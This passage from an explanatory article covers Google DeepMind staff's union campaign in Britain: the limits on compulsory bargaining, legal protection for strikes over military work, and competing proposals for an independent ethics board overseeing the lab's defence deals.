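
By 1 December the organisers expected a vote soon, but no date was public. Although the campaign has not changed any contract so far, it has brought Google into talks that the company would probably not have held otherwise. Employees told Steinhorn that the bad publicity had made management cautious about opposing the campaign.

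### What a recognised union could demand

Even a clear victory might not get the unions what their members most want. When the Central Arbitration Committee imposes recognition, the law requires an employer to bargain over only pay, hours and holidays, unless the two sides agree to discuss more. Google used almost exactly those words in its refusal in May, and Steinhorn reports that management now argues staff could not negotiate over which contracts and technologies they work on.

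Google seems to be right about the minimum the law requires. It would have to negotiate about holidays but could decline to discuss the Pentagon. Employers don't legally have to reach an agreement on any subject.

The unions would then have to rely on pressure. Liguori told Steinhorn that models like Gemini need continuous maintenance and that the companies behind them "cannot afford strikes". Strikes may be as damaging as she suggests, but British law protects strikers only when a dispute is mainly about matters such as their terms of employment or duties. A strike to make Google leave Israel might therefore not be protected, while a strike for the right to refuse military work would more likely be, because it concerns the employees' own duties.

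That makes the right to refuse the most realistic of the four demands. It would not stop Google from supplying the Pentagon, since other employees could do the work, but it would let people stay at the laboratory without working on weapons. If enough of the best researchers used it, managers would have to take their objections into account when planning projects.

### Asking again for an ethics board

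The employees' demand for an independent ethics body closely resembles what Hassabis and Suleyman had wanted from Google. The employees have asked for less power than the founders did, and in most cases have described the body in less detail.

| Who asked | Proposed members | Proposed power |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's founders, until 2021 | At first three independent directors beside three each from DeepMind and Alphabet, later six independent trustees | Legal authority over AGI |
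| Turner, March 2026 | Seven people chosen by Google's chief scientist | Advice, with a yearly report to AI staff whenever Google overruled it |
| Signers of the April 2026 letter | A standing board that included employees | Evaluating proposed military deals |
| The unions, May 2026 | Independent, with no public list of members | Oversight, with no public detail |

One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff might regain some leverage by taking part in the ethics review or deployment decisions, or by having a seat "even on the Alphabet board". The founders had sought similar leverage by trying to limit Alphabet to a minority of the seats on DeepMind's board.

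Hassabis now prefers to rely on trust rather than such structures. Turner replies that a trusted insider has worse incentives than a board, because he owns shares, likes his colleagues and identifies with the company. An employee on an ethics board would have some of the same ties. But a board that had to report each time Google overruled it would at least have left a record of what happened in April 2026, and employees would have known whether anyone had objected.

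No public body could make Google negotiate with Hassabis and Suleyman, so Pichai could end the talks whenever he liked. But if the staff's unions win their ballot, Google will have a legal duty to bargain with them, although it can still refuse to discuss an ethics board.
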